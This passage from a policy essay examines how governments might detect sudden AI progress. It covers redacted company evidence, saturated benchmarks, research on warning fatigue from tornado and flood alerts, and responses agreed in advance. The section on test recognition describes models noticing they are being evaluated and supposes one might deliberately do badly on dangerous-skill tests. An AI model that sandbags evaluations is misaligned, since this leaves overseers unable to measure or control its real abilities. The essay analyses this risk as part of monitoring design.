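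Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Globaia notes that METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's published estimate mainly because METR's includes newer, unreleased models. A monitor that used only public releases would have shown a smaller change, and shown it later. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that the October results in mathematics also came from an unreleased model.

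Companies can also describe the same figures in different ways. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version of the report was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Setting a threshold in advance is a good idea, but no one can tell clearly whether it has been crossed when the estimates are this uncertain.

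Anthropic has published an internal estimate of the share of its research and development work that AI leads. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, much faster than any index moved. A government would want this figure every month, but it has two weaknesses as a measure of sudden progress. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind it, and it counts only work that AI leads. If models improved steadily until they could lead a common type of project, the share would jump, as the record for crossing the Atlantic did in 1919.

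Earlier internal evidence was even weaker. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey about the use of its models. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Without independent access, outsiders may have little more evidence than Flyorov had when he noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing.

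### Saturated tests and models that recognise tests

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. In the formula behind the mathematics index, if a question has a = 1 and b = 0, a model whose ability rises from −1 to 1 goes from a 27% to a 73% chance of answering correctly. An equal rise in ability, from 3 to 5, only moves that chance from 95% to 99%. A large jump in ability can therefore look like a minor improvement on a saturated test, or disappear in the measurement error.

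METR's original tasks reached this point in February 2026. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling every 3.6 months, that interval spans about 13 months, so a jump of a year's progress could have gone unnoticed. Only 19 of the tasks would have taken a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

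Cotra decided that the January forecast was much too low, without waiting for a precise score. Agents had already completed a few well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a computer). A scanner could collect such examples to supplement a saturated test, though people tend to publicise successes rather than failures.

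METR has since added longer tasks, but timing people on them is slow and expensive, and METR already had to guess many of the human times in the old set. Cotra doubts whether the time horizon makes sense beyond a few weeks of work, because a team can split most long projects into short ones. Testers therefore need the next set of tasks ready before the old one saturates, or the monitor will be least accurate when progress is fastest.

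Newer models also often recognise that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The result does not show that the model hid any abilities. But a model that recognised a test of dangerous skills could deliberately do badly, which would keep its score on the old trend even if its real ability jumped.

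Testers can compare a model's results when it suspects a test with its results when it does not. If the model suspects a test in 96% of trials, only about 40 of every 1,000 would fall in the second group. The comparison is also becoming less reliable. The institute found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so a model may suspect a test without showing any sign of it. Evidence from real use, such as the freelance projects that clients accept or the software flaws that attackers exploit, avoids this problem but arrives later.

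## How people respond to warnings and false alarms

A correct alert does no good if the recipient has learned to ignore alerts. Even after human review, the hypothetical scanner that sorts 520,000 items a year would raise about 14 false alarms for every real one. Researchers have studied the effect of false alarms mostly for storms and floods, which happen often enough to provide data.

### Whether false alarms reduce trust

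The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied how people respond to false alarms in laboratory experiments, collected in the 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. In the simplest ones, he threatened participants with an electric shock, called it off and then threatened them again. They showed less fear the second time. Later experiments added tasks and ways for participants to protect themselves. But people can be less afraid and still take precautions, so field studies are a better guide for policy.

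About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different shares of false alarms, controlling for other factors. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes caused 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries than expected. False alarms affected casualties about as much as the lead time of warnings did, so the weather service could not save lives simply by issuing more warnings or fewer.

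For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people within a month of 17 storms and asked what they did when they heard a warning, which casualty figures do not show. They estimated that in counties where the false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering instead of doing nothing were about 39% lower.

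Yet the respondents hardly noticed the false alarms. When asked to rate how frequent they were on a scale from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although most of the counties had false alarm ratios above 50%. Their answers also did not predict whether they took action. A ratio that people don't notice seems unlikely to change their behaviour, so other differences between the counties may explain part of the result. Only about 11% of the people sampled responded, which is another reason for caution.

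A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. It surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. Those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more inclined to act. The survey might have missed a modest effect because ratios in the region were so high, averaging almost 90%.

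Studies of flood warnings in Japan have also had mixed results. In *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a survey of 997 people in Kyushu, those who thought warnings were often wrong were less likely to evacuate. But *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, which studied 419 people near Tokyo, found no significant effect of perceived false alarms on protective actions.

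The cry-wolf effect on the public is therefore probably real but modest, and many people still respond even where most warnings are false. How people explain a false alarm may also matter. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, 41% described a false alarm as a reasonable warning that did not come true, and 35% as a warning without good cause. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be open about what happened, because this can reduce scepticism.

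There is only weak evidence that explaining alerts helps people stay vigilant after false alarms. In *VigiFlood* (2020), French residents played a game that explained flood alerts, and the share who said they would always stay vigilant after a false alert rose from 59% to 68%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 34 people, in which case the increase amounts to three people.

A scanner's alerts go to officials and analysts, who receive many more warnings than households do. *Public health communications and alert fatigue* suggests that health workers may remember alerts less well when agencies send them too often. Lim and colleagues also cite experiments in which people responded to alarms in proportion to how likely they thought the danger was. An official who responded this way to the reviewed scanner would act on one alert in 15 and would probably ignore the real one.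 Under the cost-loss rule, the official should respond to every alert with precautions that cost little compared with the loss they could prevent.

### Stating the probability

A forecaster can try to preserve trust by issuing fewer warnings or by stating how likely the event is. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) compared the two approaches. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided on each of 60 nights whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%.

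*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives results for 354 students. A computer program advised some students to salt when the chance of a freeze reached 10%, and others when it reached 20%, 30% or 40%. Half of the students who got advice also saw the probability itself. The costs in the table are nightly averages calculated from the chance of a freeze, not from the weather that followed.

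| Program advises salting at | Share of advice that was a false alarm | Freezes missed, out of 18 | Cost with advice only | Cost with advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% saved students $16 a night, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Keeping the threshold at 20% but also showing students the probability saved $59, and perfect decisions would have saved $130. Students who saw the probability also followed the advice more often. Their trust rose from 2.4 to 2.8 on a six-point scale, though that could be due to chance.

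This is good evidence for stating probabilities, but it covers only false-alarm rates between 53% and 68%, while the reviewed scanner's rate is above 90%. Low probabilities can also discourage people from acting when they should. In LeClerc's earlier versions of the game, students who saw a chance of about 17% to 23% salted less often than students who saw only a temperature, although salting was the better choice. An official who reads that an alert has a 6.5% chance of being real may make the same mistake.

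LeClerc suggested comparing the risk with its usual level instead. For the hypothetical scanner, a reviewed alert is more than 30,000 times as likely to be a real precursor as an average item. That is accurate, but it could frighten a government into a shutdown that a 6.5% chance of a real precursor does not justify. Research on medical risks has found that relative figures can make people too cautious. An alert should therefore state the probability and the least burdensome response that it justifies.

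### Why officials do not act on warnings

Officials also ignore warnings for reasons unrelated to past false alarms. *Warning about War*, by Meyer, De Franco and Otto, studies how three governments and three international organisations received warnings about conflicts in Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine. It argues that the warnings were worse, and persuading anyone was harder, than people commonly assume when they say that leaders had plenty of good warnings but lacked the will to act. Meyer (2016) notes in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats* that many of the supposed early warnings of the Rwandan genocide were vague or not credible.

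In *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (2020), Meyer applies these findings to the weeks after the first COVID-19 alerts. Word of the outbreak had reached the American government by 31 December 2019, but Britain did not order a lockdown until 23 March, twelve weeks later. By Meyer's account, three considerations made officials slow to act:

- **Credibility.** Senior officials hear many warnings, often from people who want money, so they look for a motive. Some American officials reportedly discounted early warnings because they thought the people giving them were biased against China.
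- **The cost of acting.** British officials at first considered a lockdown like those in China and Italy inconceivable, so they did not examine the option in depth. Scientists could also have spelled out the likely number of deaths sooner.
- **Blame.** Many officials remembered that critics had accused Britain of overreacting to swine flu in 2009, which turned out much milder than expected. European governments had also planned for flu, while many Asian leaders had more dangerous viruses in mind.

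Meyer wrote in June 2020 and relied partly on press investigations, so this explanation for the delayed response is plausible but not established. Still, the memory of swine flu is an example of an apparent false alarm affecting the response to a real pandemic a decade later.

Meyer also warns against the opposite error. Inquiries after a disaster tend to recommend more warnings and earlier action, which could lead to costly overreactions and, eventually, more warnings than governments can handle. In 2009 the World Health Organization correctly judged how far swine flu would spread, but was slow to recognise and communicate that it was no more lethal than ordinary flu. A scanner that keeps reporting on a danger after the first alert, including evidence that it is smaller than it seemed, could help with both problems.

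The most effective warners in Meyer's research usually had a good track record, knew the decision-makers personally, shared their broad outlook and were willing to risk their careers. Software can have a good track record but none of the other advantages. Someone whom ministers already trust will therefore probably need to present an automated alert about AI.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

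If officials heed a warning and prevent the disaster, the warning looks false. Suppose a scanner issues 100 alerts, 20 of them about attacks that would have happened, and misses five other attacks. Officials respond to every alert and stop 15 of the 20 attacks, so ten still take place, five with an alert and five without. An evaluator who counted only those ten attacks would put the scanner's precision at 5% instead of 20%, and its recall at 50% instead of 80%. If officials stopped more of the flagged attacks, the scanner would look even worse, and they might start ignoring its alerts.

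One way to score a warning is to check whether the danger was real, rather than whether it caused harm. Tornado warnings are easy to score because taking shelter has no effect on the tornado. In the Kyushu survey, most respondents counted a flood warning as correct if the river reached a hazardous level, even if it did not overflow. An evaluator could score an alert about a planned biological attack by checking whether police found materials and instructions.

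When alerts are common and the possible harm is small, evaluators can measure the effect of a response by choosing at random which alerts to act on immediately. A security team could do this with 100 of 200 low-risk alerts. If four of those 100 led to break-ins, compared with ten of the other 100, the scanner's precision would be about 10% and the response would have prevented about 60% of the break-ins. Nobody could reasonably delay the response to a suspected catastrophe to run such a test.

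For rare events, evaluators have to estimate what would have happened if officials had responded differently, which Meyer considers necessary for judging any response fairly. They can make the estimate less arbitrary by recording, at the time of the alert, how likely a disaster is if officials act and how likely it is if they do not. They should also record what evidence would show that the danger was never real. Otherwise, anyone who raises a false alarm can claim to have prevented a disaster. Some cases will remain unresolved, as the warning about mirror life may, and evaluators should count those separately instead of calling them successes or failures.

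### Deciding on a response in advance

Other proposed remedies, such as giving alerts graded levels, have less evidence behind them than stating probabilities. *Mobile Alert and Warning in the United States and Japan* describes a workshop where a participant suggested green, yellow and red messages. The report notes that this may suit hazards that build up over time, but that alerts also cover sudden events such as earthquakes and shootings. By that reasoning, graded levels would suit warnings about AI progress better than warnings about misuse. The levels also need clear definitions, which Sentinel's colour codes lack.

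A government could also require officials to write down why they dismissed an alert. Meyer hopes that research on warnings will make it easier to hold leaders accountable for rejecting trustworthy ones, according to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019). A written reason would make this fairer by showing what the official knew at the time. It would also give evaluators a record of misses. However, officials who fear blame might pass every alert upwards. The case for such records also still rests on argument rather than experiments.

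The case for agreeing on actions beforehand is somewhat stronger. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, the odds of taking protective action were less than half as high for people without a family emergency plan as for people with one. Cautious people are more likely to make plans, so the plans may not explain the whole difference. Agreeing on a response also helps with two of the obstacles Meyer describes, because officials settle cost and responsibility before they are under pressure. The Uganda Red Cross already links flood forecasts to set actions.

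Governments have adopted rules for AI reporting more readily than rules for responding to the reports. California's and New York's laws set reporting deadlines for developers but do not commit the state to a particular response. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, comes closer to prescribing one. If a developer trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The developer must then notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks.

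Regulators can apply that trigger easily, but it measures computation rather than ability. A company using the students' replay-schedule method, which needs a tenth of the usual computation, might build an equally capable model and stay below the limit. Thresholds based on ability avoid this problem but are harder to apply, as METR found with Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A post on the OECD's blog on 4 December 2026 described a guide for policymakers that is still a proposal. The post gives its authors' views, not the organisation's. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on limited information or wait for proof that may come too late. Governments could reduce vulnerabilities, as the guide advises, and also agree on some responses in advance.

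For example, a ministry that monitors 20 AI indices could commit to repeating a measurement within two weeks whenever an index's cumulative sum passes 4, and to asking the company concerned for its internal figures. If the new measurement confirmed the change, the ministry could test that company's next model before release. By the earlier calculation, false alarms would trigger the first step less than once a year.

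Officials would also need to practice responding to alerts. Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019), in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, used a game-theory model to study how people respond to repeated evacuation orders, and found benefits in telling people when an order is only a drill. A ministry could likewise tell officials when an AI alert is a drill, so that rehearsals don't make them trust the scanner less.
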